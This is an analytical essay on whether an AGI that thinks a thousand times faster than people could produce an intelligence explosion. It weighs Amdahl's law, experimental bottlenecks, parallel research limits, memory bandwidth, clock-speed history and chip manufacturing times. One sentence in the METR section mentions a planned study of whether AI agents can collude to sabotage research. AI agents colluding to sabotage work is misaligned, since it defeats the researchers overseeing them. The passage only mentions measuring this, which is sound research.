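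The arithmetic is correct. At 1,000 lines a day, writing 45 million lines of code takes 45,000 days, or about 123 years. With Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold speed-up instead of Chiang's hundredfold one, the AI would finish in 45 days.

Loosemore and Goertzel, however, assume an AGI as able as good AI researchers, some of whom have made breakthroughs within a few years, rather than an average programmer. The fallback also needs only a good chance of a breakthrough, so Chiang's conclusion that one is not guaranteed is a weak objection. His example counts against the view that speed turns any competent program into a genius, but it provides little evidence about what an excellent researcher could do with a thousand years.

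Objecting to the locked room is more persuasive than objecting to the choice of programmer. Researchers rarely make progress alone, and *Until Its Time Comes* quotes Chiang as placing self-improvement at the level of human civilisation rather than the individual. One AGI with a thousand years to think would have no one to correct its mistakes, and everyone else's papers would seem to arrive a thousand times more slowly. Copies of the AGI could work alongside it at the same speed, but they would tend to share its blind spots.

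Even an excellent researcher has far more ideas than breakthroughs. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described research ideas as having a long tail, in which most are mediocre and a few have a very large effect. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas a year and one in 10,000 is a breakthrough. A person would have a breakthrough about once a century on average. An AGI thinking a thousand times faster would have one about every five weeks, but it would also have about 10,000 other ideas in that time, and it would need to find out which one was good. If it could not tell by thinking, it would have to run experiments.

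### Waiting time and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law also puts a number on the effect of waiting. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Let w be the share of research time that consists of waiting, and let s be the factor by which everything else speeds up. If research used to take one unit of time, it now takes w for the waiting and (1 − w)/s for the rest, so:

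```
overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)
```

If research time is 10 per cent waiting and 90 per cent thinking, making the thinking 1,000 times as fast reduces the total to 0.1 + 0.0009, or 0.1009, of the original time. Research becomes about 9.9 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 10 times.

| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed-up when thinking is 1,000 times as fast |
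|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.9% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| None | 1,000 |

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human can reach 100 times the human rate of research, the lower end of Loosemore and Goertzel's target, only if waiting takes up no more than about 0.9 per cent of research time. That is about 22 minutes in a 40-hour week, and most experimental scientists wait longer than that.

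The usual way of counting waiting time also underestimates the problem, because it leaves out the time when people do other work while an experiment runs. Suppose a project takes 100 days and its experiments run for 50 of them. The researcher spends 40 of those 50 days analysing earlier results or writing, and is idle for the other ten. If all the thinking took only a few hours, the experiments would still take 50 days, so the project would speed up by a factor of two, rather than the 9.9 calculated by counting only the idle days as waiting.

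However, Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same experiments in the same order. A mind with years to plan each experiment might need fewer of them, or find a way to run several at once. The law is therefore good for estimating the effect of faster thinking alone, but less useful for predicting what a clever AGI would do.

### Whether experiments can speed up too

Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some experiments might be slow. An AGI that wanted to move to better hardware would need a laboratory, and might have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. They compare this to pregnancy, which nine women cannot shorten to one month. But they reply that how long an experiment takes often depends on how intelligent its designer is. Instead of waiting for the crystal, the AGI might get the same information from an ingenious small-scale experiment, and advances in nanotechnology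 could speed up many other slow processes.

They support this by arguing that research laboratories today want more good scientists but find them scarce and expensive, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these laboratories had also reached the highest speed at which anyone can do experiments. Twice as many scientists would surely find some quicker methods. They also note that companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about how slow natural processes are.

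Yudkowsky similarly argues that instruments are not the bottleneck in laboratories that close at night, because if they were, nobody would let them stand idle while the researchers slept. He contrasts this with astronomy and high-energy physics, where equipment is so scarce that people use every minute of it. He writes that doubling the thinking speed of all astronomers would only make them more frustrated about telescope time.

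Both arguments show that experiments could go faster, but neither shows that they could go close to a thousand times faster. A laboratory open 40 of the week's 168 hours could run its instruments about 4.2 times as much by never closing. After that it would need more instruments or faster ones. AI research has even less to gain from longer hours, since the computers that train and test large models already run day and night. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves predict a thousand years of science in one year only if the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.

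A commenter in the forum discussion *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* thought that their reply was circular, because the AGI would have to invent its micro-experiments and nanotechnology before it could use them. Thinking faster might help it get through the existing literature, but new data require feedback from the real world and a good deal of luck. The commenter added that people could use any new technique too, which would reduce the AGI's lead. Five of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* also considered data a binding constraint in their own field, and one said that data determine "the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

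Yudkowsky answers that people make poor use of the evidence they already have. He thinks the fast AI should be pictured as a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue. Its members would draw every possible conclusion from existing data and plan each new experiment carefully. Above all, they would look for faster ways to act on the world. In 2013 some laboratories made proteins to order within 72 hours. At a thousandfold speed, each delivery would take about eight years of the civilisation's time, so its members would have a strong reason to build something quicker.

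Yudkowsky expected that an AI which could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone might soon afterwards build molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but it has not led to such machines. AlphaFold is not a fair test of his claim, which was about a superintelligence with many other abilities, but it does show that solving the intellectual part of a problem can leave most of the practical work undone. He acknowledged that new instruments take much longer to build than new algorithms take to write, and that an AI might spend some time limited by its slow access to the physical world.

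The effect of a thousandfold speed-up therefore varies by field. In pure mathematics, where researchers need little besides time to think, it could produce nearly a thousand times as many results. In astronomy it might hardly matter at first. AI research falls somewhere in between, depending on how far good judgement can replace compute-heavy experiments.

### A few fast minds or many ordinary ones

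A thousand AGIs at human speed do as much thinking in a year as one AGI running a thousand times faster, but they may not achieve the same results. The fast AGI can build each conclusion on the last for the equivalent of a thousand years, while the others have only one year each and have to divide up the work and explain their findings to one another.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World". More than 50,000 people took part over the internet. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the World team's online discussions during the game, which weakens the example a good deal. Most of the voters were also much weaker than Kasparov, whereas copies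 of an AGI would all be equally good.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies to try to estimate how much fast and numerous AI researchers would achieve. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has fewer and less talented researchers, who have only a week to work. AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

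| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that expanded quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

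An H100 is a widely used AI chip. Companies with more working time have fewer chips, so that all three can do the same total amount of computing. AutomatedCorp seems able to run a single computation for years, but Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this because its chips would really have only one year.

They think NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who believes that slow researchers would be a disaster but fast ones would barely help has to explain why today's researchers happen to think at just the speed where the benefit runs out. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could also doubt that the extra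 speed of a company like NormalCorp would be useful, and they would be wrong.

This comparison supports a large acceleration, but one well short of a hundredfold. AutomatedCorp does 2,500 times as much thinking as NormalCorp, with better researchers, yet the best guess is that it makes 20 times the progress. Much of the shortfall comes from dividing the work among more researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that having 50 times as many researchers is worth only about as much as having each researcher think three times as fast. They do not apply a similar discount to thinking speed.

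Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might not be alike. For example, companies may already have balanced their spending on staff and chips, like a wheat farmer who has the right amount of water for the land. The farmer would lose most of the crop if 99 per cent of the water disappeared, but would gain little from 100 times as much. They doubt this matters much, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and research has kept benefiting.

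A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* calculated that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and could not finish an ordinary large training run in its week. In this reader's view, SlowCorp looks helpless mainly because current methods suit companies with more staff and time. If AI research had always taken place under SlowCorp's conditions, people would have developed methods suited to them, such as automatic experiments and training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by an amount that is hard to guess, which is a serious problem for an argument that depends on intuition about how badly SlowCorp would do.

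Another reader suggested that the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than compute in general. The number of such experiments has not grown ten-million-fold, because the largest models have grown too. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the usual compute, and run many experiments near that size. The reader agreed that this was plausible but doubted that any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2 would have led researchers to today's reasoning models. A third reader expected 1,000 research groups to keep finding the same few insights, and thought a factor of 10 more likely than 20.

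### A ceiling on parallel research

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how fast progress can go, however many researchers are added. In most economic models, enough researchers could produce any rate of progress, even if each contributes less than the last. But however many engineers join a robot factory today, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, usually several times over.

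In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the "parallelization technology" that lets people and machines divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. This technology limits how much research effort is useful at any moment, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

Suppose that AI has taken over AI research and that older models would predict an explosion. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

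- The ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. Progress explodes just as the older models predict.
- The ceiling rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort. Progress still explodes, but later.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Progress becomes faster but does not keep accelerating.

Nobody has measured which of these applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. Even the third outcome would not necessarily refute Loosemore and Goertzel, who would accept steady growth if it reached a thousandfold within a century.

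Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that researchers have to coordinate. He expects AI to coordinate much better than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records, but he also thinks today's copies are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Faster thought would help with coordination because plans and discussions would take less time.

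The second reason is that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. In a training run, for example, each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the one before. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only technical advances such as faster chips can reduce the time the sequence takes.

This gives the fallback an unexpected advantage in AI research. If the AGI thinks faster because every chip runs a thousand times as fast, then training runs on the same kind of chip can speed up too. Its situation is then much more like Hutter's uniformly accelerated world, where the inhabitants notice no extra waiting and outsiders see everything happen sooner. If the AGI instead thinks faster because its owner devotes more chips to each copy, or because its program runs well on a special chip that cannot train networks, its experiments take as long as before.

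Some part of the process will probably keep its old pace even so, if only because people must build and install the new chips. In that case, according to Forethought, growth accelerates only until the generations of AI approach their minimum length, then continues at a high, steady exponential rate until ability nears its limit. Suppose the minimum is a month and each generation improves ability by 10 per cent. A thousandfold rise would then take 73 generations, or about six years, which would easily be an explosion by Loosemore and Goertzel's standard.

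### Eight hours of work in six weeks

In March 2026, METR described an exercise that simulated working with much faster assistants. Thomas Kwa, who designed it, had three colleagues play themselves for two simulated days. They pretended to have AI agents that could complete, about half the time, well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the best real agents. Everything else, including the models METR was studying, stayed as it was in February 2026.

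Most participants estimated that they got three to five times as much done as usual, though Kwa warns that these estimates may be too optimistic. They no longer had time to develop an idea before trying it, because an agent could build a first version within a couple of hours. They spent their time understanding results, checking the agents' work and deciding what to do next. They also had to plan ahead so that the agents had suitable long tasks to do overnight.

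Kwa describes the result as fast loops inside slow ones. Writing and correcting code takes minutes, short experiments take hours, and training runs, data from human volunteers or contractors, and comments from reviewers take days or weeks. Much of the other work could overlap with coding when coding was slow, but once coding takes almost no time, the other steps have to happen one after another, with little coding left to fill the waits.

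He sketched a future project to measure whether AI agents can work together to sabotage research. It would take about 42 days and include only about eight hours of work by the agents, not counting the tests. Those eight hours are less than 1 per cent of the total, so agents that worked a thousand times as fast would barely shorten the project. The longest steps include 14 days for an AI company to review the findings, ten days of waiting for access to an unreleased model and ten days of additional training for public models.

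Researchers could shorten some of these delays by guessing. For example, they might start long experiments before knowing whether they need the results. Tom Cunningham, one of the participants, suggested attaching to every draft an agent's predictions of what particular colleagues would say about it and how a planned survey or test would turn out. He would revise the draft until he could learn the most from the real answers before asking for them. A very fast AGI could make a great many such predictions, but it would still have to check the ones that mattered.

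The exercise concerns research by people with AI assistants, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel assume an AGI that can replace the people. Kwa's timetable gives a rough idea of how much replacing them would help. If all the human work and outside delays took no time, the project would still need ten days of additional training, then two days of tests on the resulting models. It would take 12 days instead of 42, making it 3.5 times as fast. Any further speedup would require an experiment that needs less computation or chips that finish the same training run sooner.

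## Whether the extra speed is available if software stays hard

If software stays hard to improve, an intelligence explosion driven by clock speed would need hardware that runs the same AI a thousand times as fast. Loosemore and Goertzel expected such hardware because computers had been getting faster for decades, and because the human brain is so slow compared with electronics that a machine with a similar design should have a lot of room to speed up.

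### Slow neurons and fast silicon

Loosemore and Goertzel make the argument from the brain in their answers to two other items on Sandberg's list, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond. A brain-like AGI whose parts signalled no faster than that would think at a human pace, and its builders could then replace the parts with faster ones. Loosemore and Goertzel call a thousandfold gain from this change a conservative estimate. They argue that the brain uses fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates because biochemistry gave evolution nothing better, not because thinking requires slow signals.

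Loosemore and Goertzel think it would be a bizarre coincidence if some other limit, such as delays in sending signals across the machine, stopped a silicon brain from running much faster than a living one. In their view, it would be as if evolution had built both versions, compared them and chosen neurons because neurons had already reached the limit. The physics supports them, because light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. A machine that signalled a thousand times as often as the brain could therefore be the size of a house without the speed of light becoming a problem.

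But this argument compares a design made of neurons with the same design made of silicon. It applies to an AGI that imitates the brain and has not yet run at silicon speed, which was reasonable to imagine in 2011. Today's AI has run on fast chips from the start. A language model's processors run at about two billion cycles a second, so the model already has whatever advantage silicon has over neurons. Making it a thousand times as fast requires chips that much faster than today's, and the slowness of neurons is no evidence that anyone can build them.

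If today's chips were close to a limit, that would not be a coincidence, because engineers compete to make chips faster until something stops them. No similar process drove the brain's speed towards the limits of silicon.

Even a brain-like AGI might not gain the full speedup from a faster clock. A chip has far fewer processing units than the brain has neurons, so each unit has to do the work of many neurons in turn, which uses up some of its extra speed.

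### Why clock speeds levelled off

Loosemore and Goertzel also wrote that hardware speed increases of up to a thousandfold were "already expected, even without large numbers of AGI systems helping out". That expectation seemed safe given the history of Intel's processors, but the same history shows that it was already out of date.

| Year | Processor | Highest clock speed at launch |
|---|---|---|
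| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 0.74 megahertz |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 5 megahertz |
| 1993 | Pentium | 66 megahertz |
| 2000 | Pentium III | 1,000 megahertz |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 megahertz |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 megahertz, in short bursts |

Clock speeds rose about 5,000-fold in the first 33 years, doubling roughly every 2.7 years, and then by only about 60 per cent in the next 20. In 2004, seven years before the essay appeared, Intel abandoned its plan for a Pentium 4 running at 4,000 megahertz (4 billion cycles a second).

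Heat stopped the rise. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to three things:

```
power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed
```

Capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor has to move for each volt. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a transistor shrinks in every dimension. If each dimension shrinks by 30 per cent, the transistor's capacitance and the voltage it needs fall by 30 per cent too, and it can switch about 40 per cent faster. It then uses half as much power and takes up half as much area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

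By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At the same voltage, a transistor that shrinks and speeds up as before uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre. So manufacturers kept clock speeds roughly constant and used the smaller transistors to fit more processors on each chip.

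More processors allow a computer to do more things at once, but they don't shorten a chain of steps that have to follow one another. According to figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, cited in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, performance on a single sequence of instructions grew by 52 per cent a year in the 1980s and by 3 per cent a year in 2018. A thousandfold gain takes about 17 years at the earlier rate and about 234 at the later one. Ordinary progress would therefore have met Loosemore and Goertzel's lenient standard of a century at the 1980s rate, but not at the 2018 rate.

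Engineers can still raise clock speed somewhat by using more power. Cerebras makes each of its chips from an entire wafer, a disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into dozens of separate chips. Its CS-4 system, announced in August 2026, uses the same generation of wafer as the previous system but runs it at twice the clock speed. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect this to nearly double the speed at which a language model answers each user. Cerebras (2026) attributes the higher clock speed to a design that delivers twice as much power to the wafer.

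The older system drew 23 kilowatts. If each doubling of speed also doubled the power, ten doublings would put about 23 megawatts, enough for a small town, through a piece of silicon 21 centimetres across.

### What limits a language model

How fast a language model generates text depends more on how quickly the processor can read the model's weights from memory than on clock speed. The model generates its answers, and any reasoning before them, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In the simplest designs, each token also requires every weight, so the processor has to read them all again for each token, usually from memory chips next to it.

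A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The chip running it might read 8 terabytes a second from memory, about the speed of NVIDIA's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025.

```
140 gigabytes ÷ 8,000 gigabytes per second = 17.5 milliseconds per token
1 ÷ 0.0175 seconds = about 57 tokens per second
```

The processor goes through about 35 million cycles in that time and spends nearly all of them waiting for data from memory. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Efficient LLM Inference* that a system serving only a few users at once uses 1 per cent or less of its capacity to do the main arithmetic. A processor with a thousand times the clock speed and the same memory would hardly generate text any faster.

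Splitting the weights across many chips gives each chip less to read, but the chips then have to stop and combine their partial results several times in each layer of the network. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer. They allow 0.2 microseconds for each exchange in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a large one. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, so it needs 240 exchanges per token.

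| Chips | Time to read the weights | Time to synchronise | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 milliseconds | None | 57 |
| 8 | 2.19 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds | 447 |
| 128 | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.36 milliseconds | 2,013 |

Using 128 times as many chips makes the model only about 35 times as fast. In the largest group, exchanging data between chips takes longer than reading from memory, and even infinitely fast memory could not raise the speed above about 2,800 tokens a second.

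These figures for the exchanges are optimistic. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives a minimum of 30 microseconds for one exchange with NVIDIA's communication software on an older machine, even if the chips combine only a single byte. At that rate, 240 exchanges take 7.2 milliseconds and cap the model at about 139 tokens a second. Cerebras (2026) points out that each added chip also slows the exchanges, so beyond some number, more chips make the model slower overall.

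Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model's speed on conventional AI chips rises with the cube root of their memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the number of weights. The rule is meant only for rough comparisons and should not be trusted over many orders of magnitude. Taken literally, it implies that a thousandfold gain in speed needs a billion times the bandwidth or a model one-millionth of the size.

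Davies and colleagues used their model to explore hardware that does not exist yet. They found that 128 chips with current memory could run a language model of 405 billion weights at about 750 tokens a second. Stacked memory, memory on the processor itself or wafer-sized chips could sustain between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second, even with a long document in the AI's context. Extra bandwidth helps a great deal at first, but beyond about four times the current level, synchronising the chips takes up a growing share of the time.

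They concluded that passing 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms, such as ones that produce more tokens in parallel. *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, put the barrier at the same level and reported an average error of 7.6 per cent against real hardware.

A large model can think faster than about 10,000 tokens a second only if someone changes its software, but the fallback is based on the assumption that this is too hard.

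### The fastest systems of 2026

Companies competed on this kind of speed for much of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI called this up to 14 times the standard speed, so the standard speed is about 54 tokens a second. That is close to the 60 tokens a second that NVIDIA gives for the most popular AI agents.

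The table compares these figures with other measurements from the year. The last column assumes that people speak at about three tokens a second.

| Model | Weights | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Not published | About 54 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Not published | Up to 750 | 250 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 981 | 330 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 3,431 | 1,100 |
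| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | Over 4,400 | 1,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Over 17,000 | 5,700 |

The Kimi and Gemma results come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports the Kimi results. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* gives the GPT-OSS figure, which is for the new Cerebras system. Kimi and GPT-OSS use only a small part of their weights for each token, which is why GPT-OSS can be faster than a model a quarter of its size.

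The Gemma test ran on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that store the model's weights in fast on-chip memory. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX enters full production* cautions that NVIDIA's system was private and not yet on sale, while its rivals' results came from services open to customers.

The test also shows that reading weights from memory is no longer the bottleneck on this machine. According to NVIDIA, each chip can read 150 terabytes a second from its memory. All 256 together could read Gemma's weights in about two microseconds, but each token took about 290 microseconds. Reading weights is therefore a very small part of the delay, and a further thousandfold increase in memory speed would barely shorten it.

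The startup Taalas achieved the highest speed by building the weights of Llama 3.1 8B permanently into the chip's circuits, which removes the delay of reading them from memory. In *28th August 2024*, Willison (2024) recorded 1,800 tokens a second for the same model on Cerebras hardware. Taalas's chip was more than nine times as fast 18 months later, partly because it stores the weights less precisely. Passing the 10,000-token barrier with a model this small is consistent with the account of Davies and colleagues, who list smaller models as one way past it.

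The drawback is that the chip can run only the model built into it (CNX Software, *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator*, 2026). Its owner can add small adjustments but can't change the original weights. This is a serious limitation for most AI companies, which replace their models every few months. The chip still suits the fallback rather well, because an AGI that has given up on improving its software doesn't need to be able to change it.

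Large models might gain from this too. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, running across many such chips. If someone built that machine and it worked as predicted, it would pass the barrier without a smaller model. It would still be only about 220 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service.

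### A thousand times as fast as what?

Whether the fallback's thousandfold gain is within reach depends on the starting point. English speakers talk at about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. If people think at about that pace, an AI a thousand times as fast would write about 3,000 tokens a second. Hardware already runs some fairly small models faster than that, and Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to run the leading models at close to 4,000. An AGI of similar size could reach this speed without inventing anything, because its owners could buy the machines.

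The answer is very different if the gain is a thousandfold over the AI's own starting speed.

| Starting point | Tokens per second | A thousand times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 3 | 3,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 54,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 750,000 |

If hardware alone can provide at most 10,000 tokens a second, an AGI that starts at 54 tokens a second can become about 185 times as fast, and one that starts at 750 about 13 times as fast. An AGI that arrives when hardware is better therefore has less to gain from improving it.

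Loosemore and Goertzel measure the explosion against the human rate of discovery, which seems to favour the human baseline. But their AGI also starts at 1H, the human level, and it is unclear what that means for an AI that already writes faster than people speak. If the AGI writes 18 times as fast as a good researcher talks but makes only as many discoveries in a year, it is getting less out of each token, and it has to become a thousand times as fast as it already is. If each of its tokens is instead worth as much as a person's, the AGI starts well above 1H, at least in thinking, and part of the explosion has happened before it does any work on hardware.

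Tokens are too crude a unit to decide between these cases. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored two points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of coding tasks while using a third as many tokens. It used a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5. If two models write equally fast but one needs only a third as many tokens, that model finishes thinking in a third of the time, even though their tokens per second are the same. The gain here came from a better model, which is a software improvement.

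The rate of speech is also a poor measure of human thought. A mathematician can see at a glance that a proof will fail and then take several minutes to explain why. People also do much of their thinking without words, and language models do much computation to produce each token.

Generating tokens faster does not speed up the whole job by the same factor, either. Cerebras compared the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on legal, financial and engineering work of equal quality. The Ultrafast version generated tokens up to 14 times as fast but finished the work only 5.6 times as fast. On hard exam questions, where generating tokens takes up more of the total time, it finished 6.9 times as fast.

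### Whether better hardware depends on software

The fallback is meant to hold even if the tool-access argument fails, so it should not rely on the same kind of software work. But much of the speed AI companies have recently gained came from software. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a service running on NVIDIA chips that writes up to eight times as fast as the standard one. OpenAI used its own models to improve the code that runs the AI on those chips. Some of the gain may come from giving each customer a larger share of a chip, so we can't credit all of it to better code.

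The free software project vLLM reports 230 tokens a second on the model DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times the speed most companies offer for it, although the hardware may also differ. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. According to Epoch AI, this can double the large model's speed at no extra cost and with no loss of quality.

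Even the fastest new chips are slow without the right software. NVIDIA's Groq system depends on a compiler that schedules every transfer between its 256 chips in advance, down to the clock cycle, so that no chip has to check whether data from another is ready. The system needed both the hardware and this compiler to reach 3,431 tokens a second.

Designing a chip is largely software work. Engineers describe the circuits in a language that looks much like ordinary source code. Other programs turn the description into a layout of billions of transistors, which involves approximating answers to NP-complete problems. Engineers then test the design in simulation for months, because a finished chip is harder to patch than a program. In 1994 customers found that Intel's Pentium sometimes divided numbers wrongly, because five entries were missing from a table of 1,066. Replacing the chips cost Intel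 $475 million.

The dependence matters only if the same difficulty affects both kinds of software. An AGI could fail to find a better way to reason and still be very good at making existing code run faster, the kind of work where AI has made its largest gains. The fallback still works if the objection is only that minds are hard to improve. But the word "complexity" suggests a broader objection, that every large and intricate program is hard to improve. That would also apply to chip design, so the AGI could not avoid the problem by working on hardware instead.

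Loosemore and Goertzel could answer that human engineers have coped with this complexity for decades. The 5,000-fold rise in clock speeds shows that people can make hardware much faster without understanding how to improve a mind. But it didn't cause an intelligence explosion, because the engineers' own brains didn't get faster. An AGI running on chips it designed would speed itself up, which is the loop Chalmers describes. But people would already have made the easier improvements to the chips it started with.

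### More effort for each improvement

Chips have become much harder to improve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that sustaining Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by about 7 per cent a year, so the research effort needed doubled about every ten years.

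This problem is manageable for the fallback. At that rate, another 20 years of doublings, enough for a thousandfold increase in transistors, would require research effort to grow about fourfold, and thousands of copies of an AGI could supply far more than that.

However, Bloom and colleagues measured the number of transistors, which kept doubling after clock speeds levelled off. A thousand times as many transistors can run many more copies of an AGI, but will not necessarily make each copy think faster. Running more copies may well be the better use of future hardware, but this argument differs from the clock-speed fallback because it requires research that can be divided among many copies.

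AI has begun to help design chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying grids of numbers, and Google's engineers included the simpler version in a forthcoming AI chip. That October OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had considerably reduced the area of parts of its first chip. He added that human experts could have found the same improvements, but some were so far down their lists that reaching them would have taken another month.

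In a more ambitious project, the startup Verkor reported in March 2026 that its agent, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The design would run at 1.48 gigahertz, well under half the clock speed of a Pentium 4 from 2004, and Verkor tested it only in simulation. The automation is impressive, because engineers normally take many months over such a layout, but it is not evidence that AI can find a way around the heat that stopped clock speeds from rising.

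### Designing and building the chips

Faster design would shorten only part of the wait for a new chip. Google's engineers took 15 months to design, test, build and install their first AI chip, which was unusually quick. An AGI that thought much faster could cut the design work to days, but an advanced wafer still spends about three months in the factory while machines build its circuits layer by layer. If the chip came back with a fault, the AGI would have to correct the design and wait again.

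Small changes to a chip's design can be quicker. Ljubisa Bajic, a co-founder of Taalas, wrote in February 2026 that the company could turn a new model into a chip in two months, because most of the circuits stay the same from one model to the next. An AGI that wanted to run its existing software as fast as possible could therefore have its first specialised chips fairly soon. It could get this speedup only once, and would then need a better kind of chip to go faster.

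A new manufacturing process usually also needs a new or rebuilt factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024, with a process it was already using in Taiwan. The machines inside take even longer to develop. Forethought estimates that a successor to today's chip-printing equipment would take decades.

If each doubling of speed took only one three-month run through an existing factory, the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold gain would take two and a half years. If each required a new factory that took three and a half years to build, they would take 35 years. Both are within the century that Loosemore and Goertzel allow. But both calculations hold only if ten more doublings are physically possible, and the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors did not double in the 20 years after 2004.
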